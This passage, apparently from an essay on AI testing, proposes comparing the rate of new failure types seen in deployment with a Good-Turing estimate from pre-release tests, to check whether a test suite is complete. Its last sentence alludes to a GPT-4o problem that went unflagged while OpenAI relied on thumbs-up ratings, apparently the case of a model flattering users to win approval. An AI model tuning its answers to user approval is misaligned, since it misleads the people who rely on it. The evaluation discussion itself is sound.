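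A company could attach an indicator to its completeness claim in the same way, by counting how often deployment produces a kind of failure that isn't on the list and comparing that rate with the Good-Turing estimate from its tests. If the estimated chance of a new kind of failure is 0.06%, but engineers report new kinds in 0.5% of their sessions, the company knows its tests have missed something, even if it doesn't yet know what. The indicator would not have flagged the problem with GPT-4o while OpenAI relied on thumbs-up ratings.
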